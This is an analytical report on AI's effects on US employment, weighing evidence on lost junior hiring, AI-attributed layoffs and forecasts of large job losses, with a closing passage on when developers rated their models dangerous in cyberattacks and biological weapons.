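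These are good reasons not to treat November 2022 as the start of AI displacement, but they are weaker as a rebuttal of the Stanford study. Benefit claims mostly count people who had a job and lost it, and the ADP records suggest that few young people lost jobs to AI. A graduate who never gets hired usually can't claim benefits. The LinkedIn profiles do cover graduates, but their data on new jobs stops in December 2024, and the ADP gap has kept widening since.

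The revised Stanford study partly answers the question of timing. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Young workers' employment in these occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020, then fell back to roughly its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. If the decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

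The answer on interest rates is less convincing. Adjusting for them in the table makes little difference, but the adjustment relies on a pre-2020 measure that mostly reflects how rates affect goods-producing industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues admit that it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Their stronger point is that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilized and begun to fall.

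Employers could also have stopped hiring before AI was good enough to do the work, because they expected it to improve. That would explain why the trouble started early. But Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers showed employers evidence of what AI can do. The employers raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans.

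#### A general shortage of openings

The St. Louis Fed's business-cycle explanation could account for a gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI, as well as between younger and older workers. Exposed jobs are more likely to require a degree, so more of the people in them start work at 22 or later. A general hiring freeze would therefore reduce their numbers faster.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar divergence appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where people start work at more similar ages in exposed and unexposed jobs. The sample of 18- to 21-year-olds is small and noisy. This evidence makes it less likely that a hiring freeze explains the whole divergence, but a freeze could still have made an AI effect look larger than it is.

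#### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler, in *The Broken Ladder* (2026), propose that remote work caused the fall in junior hiring. If new staff learn by sitting near experienced colleagues, a company whose experienced staff work from home has less reason to hire beginners. They found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work, using professional profiles and job advertisements collected by Revelio Labs.

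The Stanford researchers repeated the analysis on ADP's records and got the opposite result. For each additional standard deviation of AI exposure, the junior share of an occupation's new hires fell by about 1.1 percentage points between 2019 and 2025. When they added remote work to the model, the estimated fall grew to 1.5 points, and remote work no longer had a negative effect. However, nearly half of the 1.1-point fall had occurred by 2022, which gives some support to Frank and colleagues.

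Nobody has settled which of the two datasets is more representative. One study defines "junior" by age and the other by a seniority label. The best argument that remote work doesn't fully explain the gap is that it also appears in jobs that people can't do from home. Receptionists, bank tellers and filing clerks are fairly exposed to AI, and few of them switched to remote work.

#### Firms and countries that adopted AI

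Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used American résumés and job advertisements to study employers' adoption of AI rather than exposure scores, and found that fewer people were entering junior roles. *AI and jobs*, a literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports that among junior staff at American companies adopting AI, graduates of mid-tier universities fared worst. Adoption data are better evidence of whether AI has reduced employment, but companies choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been planning to employ fewer beginners.

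Research in Denmark has reached a different result. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked workers' chatbot use to administrative records, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that any effects it found were smaller than 1 percent. According to Frank and colleagues, a second round of the research found that nearly everyone uses chatbots in workplaces that support their use, but there was still no measurable effect on earnings.

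The Danish result is strong evidence against large effects on people who already have jobs. It conflicts less than it seems to with the Stanford study, which also reports little change in pay and no rise in separations. Earnings data reveal little about people who never get hired.

Online freelance work has changed much faster. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for skills AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, has fallen by 20 to 50 percent on online platforms. A client can stop commissioning translations, whereas a company with a translation department has contracts, managers and habits to deal with. This difference roughly illustrates the adoption lag.

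#### Whether ADP's clients resemble the country

Even if AI explained the whole gap at ADP's clients, the gap could be smaller elsewhere. Compared with the country as a whole, the sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturers, wholesalers and workers in exposed occupations, and underrepresents shops and restaurants.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in ADP's records but by only 2.2 points in the survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The Census Bureau's revision of its 2024 population estimates, largely because of immigration, complicates the comparison. Without the bureau's population weights, the survey's gap is 4.7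 points, still much smaller than ADP's.

The two sources do agree about white-collar industries. In professional services, information and finance, the gap was 23.1 points in ADP's records and 21.3 in the survey. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing much faster than unexposed ones. The gap is therefore probably real in the industries where most people would expect AI to arrive first, but the 19 percent figure may not apply to young workers across the country.

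### Why national unemployment has hardly moved

The headline employment figures show little sign of job losses from AI. Horsley's *Hiring jumps* (2026) reports that unemployment dipped to 4.1 percent in October 2026 and employers added 165,000 jobs. ETV Bharat's *US Unemployment Claims Tumble To 181,000, Lowest Since 1969* (2026) notes that forecasters expected the same unemployment rate for November. New claims for unemployment benefits had just fallen to their lowest weekly total in 57 years. One economist warned that figures around Thanksgiving are unreliable, but claims had been close to 200,000 a week since mid-September and had not exceeded 230,000 in any week that year.

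A 19 percent gap can coexist with these figures because it affects a small part of the workforce. People aged 22 to 25 make up a little under 10 percent of the workers in the ADP sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. Rounding their share up to 10 percent, the missing jobs as a share of all employment are

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 0.011,

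or about 1.1 percent. If every missing worker were unemployed and looking for a job, that would add about one percentage point to the unemployment rate, spread over more than three and a half years.

The real effect should be well below that ceiling, because many of those young people took jobs in less exposed occupations and others may have stayed in education. The table repeats the calculation with narrower definitions of what young workers lost.

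| What counts as lost | Calculation | Share of all employment |
|---|---|---|
| The full gap with less exposed peers | 10% × 57% × 19% | 1.1% |
| The actual fall in exposed jobs | 10% × 57% × 11% | 0.6% |
| The fall in all jobs held by the age group | 10% × 1.9% | 0.2% |

The last row is probably closest to what would show up in unemployment, although it assumes that the age group's employment would otherwise have stayed flat, when employment in every older group grew. The census comparison also suggests that the national gap is smaller than ADP's. If it were only a sixth as large, as the ratio of 2.2 to 13.2 points implies, even the first row would shrink to about 0.2 percent.

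An extra 0.2 points of unemployment over three and a half years is too small to distinguish from the economy's ordinary movements. Even the 1.1 percent ceiling is only a little over half of the two-point rise in the Free Systems essay's guess about backlash. To reach two points, the job losses would also have to spread well beyond young workers. If workers aged 26 to 30 developed the same gap, the affected share of employment could roughly double, but so far their employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind by much less.

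Goldman Sachs also finds a small average effect. In September 2026 its economists estimated that employment in the United States, Canada and France grows 0.1 percentage points more slowly per year for each 10 percent of exposure to AI, according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026). At that rate, employment in an occupation with 50 percent exposure would grow half a point more slowly each year, or nearly two points in total since ChatGPT's release. That is close to the two-point difference between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the overall average in ADP's records, though the two studies may not measure exposure the same way.

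Averages like these can hide large losses in particular jobs. Goldman also found employment in American call centers 39 percent below its trend. Call-center losses are worth watching because they affect workers of all ages and may be large enough in some towns for everyone to notice. However, the trend is a guess at what employment would have been without AI, and companies were moving call-center work abroad long before chatbots could do it.

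### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The public hears more about layoffs than about any of this. The usual source for layoff figures is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it counts the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and records the reasons they gave. It has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Employers cited AI for 121,401 job cuts from January through October 2026, according to Infobae, and for another 20,992 in November, according to ПРАЙМ's *Американцы потеряли больше 200 тысяч рабочих мест из-за внедрения ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on Challenger's figures. The table uses these figures and the totals in Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) to compare the first eleven months of 2026 with the same months of 2025.

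| Announced cuts, January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Citing AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| All other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| AI's share | 5% | 21% |

Job cuts that employers blame on AI have risen by 160 percent in a year, while total cuts have fallen by 41 percent. The fall in the total is weak evidence about AI's effect on jobs either way, because more than half of it comes from government. Government cuts dropped by 92 percent to 23,794, which implies that they were close to 300,000 in the same months of 2025. Retailers and warehouses also announced far fewer cuts. Blumenfeld reports that employers' hiring plans rose by 36 percent.

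The number of job cuts attributed to AI is small compared with the normal turnover of the labor market. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts over eleven months, fewer than the number of people who filed for unemployment benefits in the last week of November, when filings were the lowest since 1969. If everyone affected by the AI cuts were out of work at the same time, the unemployment rate would rise by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

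#### AI as a pretext

Employers don't have to prove that AI caused a layoff, and some have reasons to say it did. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which executives cite AI for cuts actually caused by weak results, a need to save money or overhiring during the pandemic. A company that says it is reorganizing around AI sounds better run than one that admits it hired too many people. Investors are also interested in the subject. More than half of the technology companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, mentioned AI and employment together when discussing their third-quarter results, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported by Infobae.

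The monthly numbers change too abruptly to be a good measure of what AI can do. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Some of this variation is chance, since a few large companies can dominate a month, but it also reflects what employers choose to emphasize. When the October figures came out, Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that employers' reasons had shifted from technology to the economy. A month later he said AI "was back in a big way", as reported in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

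At earlier peaks, the companies citing AI for job cuts were mostly technology companies, but in November Challenger pointed to insurers and makers of consumer products. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record. If AI layoffs keep spreading to ordinary businesses, more people will know someone who lost a job to AI, and the trend will be harder to dismiss as a correction in technology hiring.

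Some of the cuts are also years away. Procter & Gamble said in November that it planned to reduce the workforce that makes and supplies its products by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. Challenger counts cuts in the month employers announce them, but workers may leave over several years or retire instead of being laid off.

Surveys suggest that AI is rarely the main reason firms cut staff. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, including the United States, and published the results on December 1. Infobae reports that 11 percent of firms that use AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12 percent of firms that don't, while 39 percent of the AI users had added staff. Of the firms that made reductions, 9 percent said AI had played an important part and another 24 percent said it had played a minor one. So about 1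 percent of firms that use AI had made cuts in which it played an important part, and fewer than 4 percent had made cuts in which it played any part.

Those percentages count each firm once, whatever its size, so they could miss large cuts at a few big companies. But the employers' answers are consistent with the Stanford study on which workers are most affected. Of the employers who said AI had contributed to reductions, 47 percent said inexperienced staff had been affected more than experienced staff, and only 9 percent said the reverse.

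People who believe AI took their jobs may demand a response whether or not they are right, so exaggerated claims could make job losses from AI visible sooner. Such claims could also delay that visibility if reporters and voters learn to distrust them before they become accurate.

#### Losses that nobody announces

Challenger's count can also miss displacement because it depends on employers announcing cuts and giving AI as the reason. In November, employers attributed 25,107 cuts to market and economic conditions, more than they attributed to AI, and another 8,092 to restructuring, according to Interfax's *Число увольнений в компаниях США в январе-ноябре упало до минимума* (2026). AI may have contributed to those decisions without being mentioned. A manager who expects software to take over a task can also choose not to replace people who resign.

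Jobs that employers never advertise are even harder to detect, and the ADP records suggest that these make up most of the loss among young workers. Suppose one company lays off 100 managers after a bad year and tells the press that it is preparing for AI, though no software has taken over any of their work. Another company uses AI for tasks it used to give to trainees, and quietly hires 100 graduates instead of its usual 200. Challenger would count 100 jobs lost to AI at the first company and none at the second.

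## Forecasting when job losses become large

Job losses that nobody announces can grow for years without becoming a political issue. How soon the public notices them depends mainly on the adoption lag, which some forecasters expect to end within a few years and others expect to last decades.

### From a capable model to a smaller payroll

An insurer can't lay off its claims clerks the day a new model can correctly decide which claims to pay. Someone first has to build a reliable product around the model and connect it to the insurer's records. The insurer then has to buy the product and reorganize the office so that the hours saved add up to whole jobs. Managers can then hire fewer clerks, leave posts empty when people resign, or lay people off.

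Errors delay the first step. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher, compared AI with a spreadsheet on a Goldman Sachs podcast in mid-2026. Excel has a narrow range of uses but never multiplies wrongly, so a company can build it into a process without checking its results. AI has a much wider range of uses but sometimes makes mistakes. Tawil points out that people may still have to check all of a model's work even if it is right 99 percent of the time. If a clerk needs ten minutes to decide a claim and six to check the AI's decision, the insurer saves 40 percent of the clerk's time. When mistakes are serious, such as an invented citation that gets a legal brief thrown out, checking can take nearly as long as doing the work.

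A product that works may still cost too much or break the law. Thompson says a system accurate enough for a particular job can be too expensive to run. Software that checks in patients at a doctor's office soon needs access to their private medical records. Licensing rules in medicine, law and finance restrict what AI may do, and it is often unclear who is liable for its errors. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics who spoke on the same podcast, thinks most large employers are still waiting for easy-to-use applications. Having staff write their own prompts takes time and gives unreliable results.

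Reorganizing the work is difficult because most jobs combine tasks that AI can do with tasks that it can't. If AI takes over 30 percent of the work of each of ten clerks, the office has three people's worth of spare time, but every clerk still has plenty to do. To save three salaries, managers have to combine the remaining tasks into seven jobs. The effect on workers also depends on which tasks AI takes over. In Thompson's two examples, satellite navigation took over the most expert part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets, so many more people could do the job and pay fell, while spell-checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading, leaving fewer but better-paid proofreaders.

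Cheaper output can also create enough extra demand to save the jobs. Suppose AI lets each worker produce *g* times as much, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. If the price elasticity of demand is *ε*, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about *ε* percent, employment changes by a factor of

*g*^(*ε* − 1).

If output per worker rises by 25 percent, *g* is 1.25. Employment then falls by 11 percent if *ε* is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises by 12 percent if it is 1.5. Tawil quotes the economist David Autor, who considers demand for health care, education and computer code almost limitless. Legal work may be different, since companies wouldn't necessarily sue each other twice as often if lawyers cost half as much. In farming, productivity rose so much in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries that demand couldn't keep up, and employment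 collapsed.

#### A reduction that takes until 2030

Some of Procter & Gamble's automation technology already works, but the staff reductions will still take years. The company ran its first factory shift without technicians in 2024, at a Gillette plant in Berlin. It now has 15 sites that can run unattended for hours and plans more in 2027. In November 2026, it announced plans to cut its supply-chain workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. That workforce has about 65,000 employees and contractors, including buyers, planners and engineers as well as factory staff, according to People Matters' *P&G plans to cut 20-30% of supply-chain workforce as factory automation expands*.

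The plan therefore eliminates between 13,000 and 19,500 jobs. Spread evenly over four years, that is 5 to 7.5 percent of the original workforce each year. A company can often shrink that fast largely by not replacing people who retire, resign or finish a contract. Some of the automation covers night shifts that were already hard to staff, and employees in Berlin can move to daytime work.

AI is only part of the explanation. Procter & Gamble also uses warehouse robots and has experimented with driverless trucks. It has been cutting supply jobs for several years. RTTNews' *P&G Plans To Cut Up To 30% Product Supply Jobs By 2030* (2026) reports that the company expects higher costs for materials, energy and transport to reduce its profit by about $1.4 billion this fiscal year. Its office staff are shrinking at a similar pace. In 2025 the company announced 7,000 job cuts over two years, about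 15 percent of its non-manufacturing workforce, according to CBS News' *Procter & Gamble says it will cut 7,000 jobs*.

Procter & Gamble announced its job cuts much more suddenly than it will carry them out. Blumenfeld reports that consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, the most in any month since at least 2012, and that Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states with 15,790. The company's plan probably accounts for most of both figures.

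### Why the lag could last for decades

The best-known argument for a long lag comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call their position AI as Normal Technology. They divide the path from invention to economic effect into four stages: developers improve the models, companies turn models into products, users learn to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. The speed of each stage is limited, and better models can't remove the limits on the later ones, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. They say neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about their argument.

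Their example of the last stage is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm the delay does. Their example from an earlier stage supports their argument less well. Nearly a year after developers released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so a change to one product removed most of that delay.

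Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but they decline to say what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan gives the timescale for transformative effects as "over decades."

The usual precedent is factory electrification, which the economic historian Paul David used to explain why computers had been slow to raise productivity. Many early factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. These first attempts brought little advantage, according to a discussion from the technology publisher O'Reilly. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the floor to suit the work, often in a new building. Tawil says the process took more than forty years.

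Current figures suggest that AI adoption is at the start of a long process. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from about 18 percent in November 2025 to about 22 percent in July 2026. If it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50 percent in early 2031. But new technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly, so this projection may underestimate adoption. The survey also provides little information about jobs. Companies answer yes or no, as Tawil points out, so a firm where one manager drafts emails with a chatbot can count the same as a firm that has automated its accounts department. And because the figure is a share of firms, a company with five employees counts as much as one with 50,000.

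### Why the lag could be much shorter

An office can use AI in its existing building, with the computers and internet connection it already has. The supplier can improve the product for every customer overnight. Developers also send their own engineers to help customers with early difficulties, as OpenAI has done with the tractor maker John Deere.

Companies are buying AI quickly. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. This is strong evidence against a long delay in buying AI, but weaker evidence about jobs, because a company can spend a lot on AI before it reorganizes anything, and some of the money comes from software developers who use AI to write more code.

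AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, could also reduce the need to redesign work around individual tasks. If an agent can take a customer's complaint, look up the order, issue the refund and write the reply, the employer can hand over the whole workflow. New companies have no old workflows to replace. Tawil cites an experiment in which startups chosen at random for training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. If companies built around AI win customers from older rivals, jobs can disappear at firms that never adopted AI.

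Call centers show how this might look, because usable tools arrived there early. As in the United States, call center employment is below its trend in Canada, by 33 percent, and in Germany, by 27 percent, according to Financial Express' *300mn jobs exposed*. Offshoring could explain part of the Canadian and German shortfalls.

The lag between AI capability and job losses should be shortest in software development, because the models are good at it, the users understand AI, and tests can catch many of the errors. Yet MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. Evidently, releases also depend on other work, since people still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks. Agents would have to take over much of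 that work before a company could produce the same software with far fewer people. The extra code may also take time to become finished products, in which case the gap between coding activity and releases will narrow.

The two sides are partly describing different employers. A hospital may need twenty years to reorganize around AI, while a company that buys customer service from a contractor can switch when the contract ends. Companies like the latter could cause visible job losses on their own. Acemoglu estimates that eight or nine million Americans work in the jobs he considers most vulnerable, which are in customer service and back offices. If employers eliminated a quarter of those jobs in two years, at least two million jobs would disappear, while the average American firm might still barely use AI.

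### How a recession could compress the losses

A growing company has little reason to risk a disruptive reorganization to save a few salaries. When sales fall, it has to cut costs anyway, so managers who have postponed automation have a reason to go through with it. They can then leave the jobs unfilled when customers return.

Economists at Goldman Sachs see this pattern in earlier waves of automation. David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei wrote in October 2025 that employment in routine occupations had fallen sharply in past recessions, especially after productivity booms, and had not recovered. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the bank repeated their warning in 2026. Joseph Briggs, who leads the bank's global economics team, argued on October 22, 2026, that automation causes limited disruption in a healthy economy and much more in a downturn,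 according to Infobae's *Goldman Sachs prevé que la IA desplace a uno de cada once* (2026). Briggs also examined 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit hard, including film projectionists, filing clerks and bank tellers. Employment in these occupations fell by an average of 25 percent in the five years after their decline began. He chose extreme cases and treats them as a likely ceiling for AI.

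People who lose jobs to technology in a recession also have more trouble finding new ones. Workers displaced by technology stay unemployed longer than other displaced workers, and a recession widens that gap by about three weeks, according to Goldman research on past displacement reported by Fortune (2026). It also widens the gap in the risk of leaving the labor force by about five percentage points.

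A rough calculation shows why timing matters. Briggs expects AI to displace 15 million American workers over ten years. If that happens evenly and each person takes six months to find another job, about 750,000 people are unemployed because of AI at any time, or 0.4 percent of the labor force. If a recession instead concentrates a third of the displacement in one year and finding a job takes nine months, the number peaks at 3.75 million, or 2.2 percent of the labor force. That exceeds the two-point rise in the Free Systems essay's guess about backlash, even without counting people who lost their jobs for other reasons.

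But the same guess also requires a clear story that AI is to blame, and in a recession voters would have plenty of others to blame, including the president and the Federal Reserve. AI's role might become clearer a year or two later, if profits and output recovered but jobs did not. A recession could therefore bring the job losses forward by years without bringing public anger at AI forward as much.

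Goldman doesn't expect large AI job losses soon. It predicts another year of little hiring or firing in 2027, with AI displacement having a larger effect only in later years. According to Business Today's *Global economy to grow 2.8% in 2027*, the bank reasons that AI affects the economy in two phases. Companies are now in the first, building data centers and buying chips, and ordinary businesses reorganize in the second. Goldman expects worldwide AI investment to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027.

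Data center construction adds roughly 9,000 American jobs a month, which offsets much of the loss in office work. But IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that the boost to growth from AI investment could peak by early 2027. If investment then fell sharply, construction workers would lose their jobs just as other employers came under pressure to automate. Such a recession would probably also slow frontier AI, because the same investment pays for developers' chips.

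### Comparing the forecasts

Tawil sorts the main views into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. The "patient" expect a gradual change over several decades, because AI still lacks some abilities, makes too many mistakes and takes a long time to adopt. The "excited" expect AI to create more work than it destroys. The first two camps disagree mostly about speed, while the third makes a claim about the net effect on work, so they can't be compared directly. All three could be right at different times, for instance if adoption were slow until a technical breakthrough sped it up.

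#### Amodei's warning

The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in May 2025 that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. A rise to that range from the October 2026 rate of 4.1 percent would mean 10 to 27 million more unemployed Americans.

The warning combines two shocks of very different size, the loss of half of entry-level jobs and unemployment of 10 percent. In ADP's payroll records, workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations make up less than 6 percent of employment, so losing half of those jobs would add at most about three percentage points to unemployment. Some entry-level workers are older, but unemployment of 10 percent would still require heavy losses among experienced staff, who so far show no employment gap like the one at entry level.

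The early end of Amodei's range has passed without the job losses he predicted, and the late end runs until May 2030. He has also softened his message. At an event in May 2026, he suggested that automating one task can expand the human work that remains, according to Infobae. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further and said his company had been "pretty wrong" about AI's social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now, as Barchart's *Billionaire Sam Altman Says OpenAI Was ‘Pretty Wrong’ About AI Jobs* reports. Executives who sell AI have reasons both to advertise its power and to play down its harm, so their old warnings and new optimism should count for little without data.

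#### What economists expect by 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14 percent chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outperforms all software engineers and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. They gave another 47 percent to a "moderate" scenario, in which AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days. Even so, their overall forecasts for the economy stayed near existing trends, with unemployment of around 5 percent.

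Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist expects unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030. That figure understates how many people would be without work, because the economists also expect labor force participation to fall from 62.6 to 59.1 percent. At the institute's rate of 2.76 million people per percentage point, nearly ten million people would have left the labor force and would not count as unemployed. Many of them would be retiring anyway, and the institute attributes about half of the longer decline, to 2050, to AI. The economists are also very uncertain. For participation in 2030 in the rapid scenario, HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* gives an 80 percent range from 54.7 percent, which would be a social upheaval, to 62.3 percent, which is almost the present rate.

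The economists' main reasons for expecting limited disruption were slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an aging population. Employment figures so far are consistent with their view. Their 14 percent probability of rapid progress is more doubtful, because they gave it before most of the 2026 models came out. Someone who thinks rapid progress is much more likely can accept everything else they said and still expect considerably more disruption.

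#### Displacement spread over a decade

Briggs instead counts everyone who has to leave a job because of AI at any point in ten years, even if they find another the following week. He forecasts 15 million such workers, about 9 percent of the total. He assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent and applies the historical relationship between productivity gains and displacement. He expects AI to raise unemployment by less than one percentage point in any year. The economy already creates about 30 million jobs a year and destroys about 29 million, so losing an extra 1.5 million a year would increase job destruction by roughly 5 percent.

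In August 2025 Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong had put displacement at 6 to 7 percent, with a possible range of 3 to 14 percent. The estimate rose to 9 percent largely because the method changed. The old figure counted people unemployed at a given moment, and the new one also includes people who quickly find work or give up looking.

The forecast's main weakness is its reliance on a historical relationship, because past machines rarely threatened so many kinds of office work at once. Goldman's short-term predictions have also been only partly right. In January 2026, Storyboard18's *Goldman Sachs flags AI-driven job cuts risk in 2026* (2026) reported that the bank expected AI-related job losses to continue during the year and spread beyond technology firms. Employers blamed AI for many more cuts in 2026, but by November the bank's economists wrote that a layoff wave had not materialized.

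Acemoglu, whom Tawil places among the patient, expects net job losses of less than 2 to 4 percent within five years. He thinks 2027 will bring slightly more layoffs or slower hiring in jobs where AI can replace some tasks. Beyond ten years, he expects larger losses if companies keep investing in replacing workers instead of helping them. He considers a breakthrough in robotics the biggest uncertainty because physical tasks make up about half of American work.

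#### What employers say they will do

Employers' plans are a useful check on these forecasts because employers make the hiring decisions. In mid-2026, Rost and Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms for *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026). The managers expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, most of all for entry-level staff. The researchers had predicted that firms would increase their hiring of experienced staff to supervise the AI, but managers expected to hire fewer of them too.

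The study also included an experiment in which managers imagined a lasting need for extra capacity. It randomly varied whether the work was standardized or required judgment and knowledge of the context. Managers who considered the more complex work were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior employee. This suggests that job losses will spread from simple entry-level work to harder work only as managers come to trust AI with it. The experiment measured intentions, though, and German firms may behave differently from American ones, which can usually dismiss people more easily.

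American employers give similar answers. In a June 2026 survey by GMAC, the organization behind a widely used business-school entrance test, one in three employers had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring, according to the Miami Herald. The survey doesn't show how many roles each had replaced. If firms follow these plans, displacement will increase over the next two years in its least visible form, with employers not hiring for entry-level roles.

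#### When unemployment would rise by two points

The table converts each forecast into the date by which unemployment would be about two percentage points above its October 2026 level. The date for Amodei's warning assumes that unemployment rises steadily from October 2026 to May 2030, and the date for Acemoglu's forecast assumes that everyone who loses a job stays in the labor force.

| Forecast | Date made | Probability given | Two-point rise |
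|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 20 percent unemployment | May 2025 | None | Spring 2027 |
| Amodei, 10 percent unemployment | May 2025 | None | Around the start of 2028 |
| Economists, rapid AI progress | October 2025 to February 2026 | 14 percent for the scenario | About 2030 |
| Acemoglu, net losses under 2 to 4 percent | Mid-2026 | None | By 2031, only in the upper part of his range |
| Briggs, 9 percent displaced over ten years | October 2026 | None | Not expected without a recession |

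The first row already looks very unlikely, since unemployment would have to start rising by more than a third of a percentage point every month. The second would need a sharp break from the 2026 pattern within about a year, and the most plausible cause is a recession.

Recent progress in capabilities has weakened the patient camp's argument. Tawil's paper, from April 2026, cites AI's poor results on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that its success at coding might be an exception. The best score then was about half a percent, but in September the ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under the foundation's standard conditions. On adoption and employment, the patient camp has been closer to the truth than the alarmed camp. The excited camp can point to jobs in data-center construction, but those may end when the buildings are finished, and few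 laid-off call-center workers can retrain as electricians in a month.

Job losses could become visible sooner than any date in the table, because that would take far less than a two-point rise. But unless there is a recession or the AI that employers can buy suddenly improves, the forecasts based on the most evidence are that losses large enough to sway an election will arrive in 2030 or later, if at all.

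## Dating the dangerous capabilities

AI developers say that two of the capabilities a slowdown might have prevented have already arrived or are about to. In September 2026 OpenAI put a model in its highest risk category for cyberattacks, and in November Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Nobody claims to have AI that can do AI research without people. Forecasts for that or something like it range from late 2027 to around 2050.

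### Help with cyberattacks and weapons

The leading developers publish policies that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Each company defines its own thresholds for these capabilities, runs most of the tests and announces the results. It may also let outsiders test the model, but no outside body decides when the model has reached a threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only the goal. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution. In August it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical.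 On September 1, about seven months after the first High designation, it named Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. Anthropic similarly released one underlying model in two variants on November 9, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and offers Mythos only to vetted organizations, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

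Restricting access works only while nobody else has an equivalent model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are often a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If the Chinese lag is the same for hacking, a Chinese developer could match Astra between March and September 2027. Several Chinese companies let anyone download their models, and users can strip the restrictions from a downloaded model. A few American companies could therefore lose exclusive control of this capability before large job losses begin.

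In early December three US government cybersecurity offices issued a joint statement about recent advances in cryptography and hacking. The government and eight technology companies also urged everyone to move quickly to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* of his weekly newsletter, took this as a warning about what AI may be able to break, but he was still waiting for clearer facts.

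Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological weapons are more mixed. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its stricter threshold, which concerns help with creating novel weapons, but also said that the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Such actors already have money and trained staff, while McGuire claims that AI can guide people with no biology training, a much larger group, through engineering a virus.

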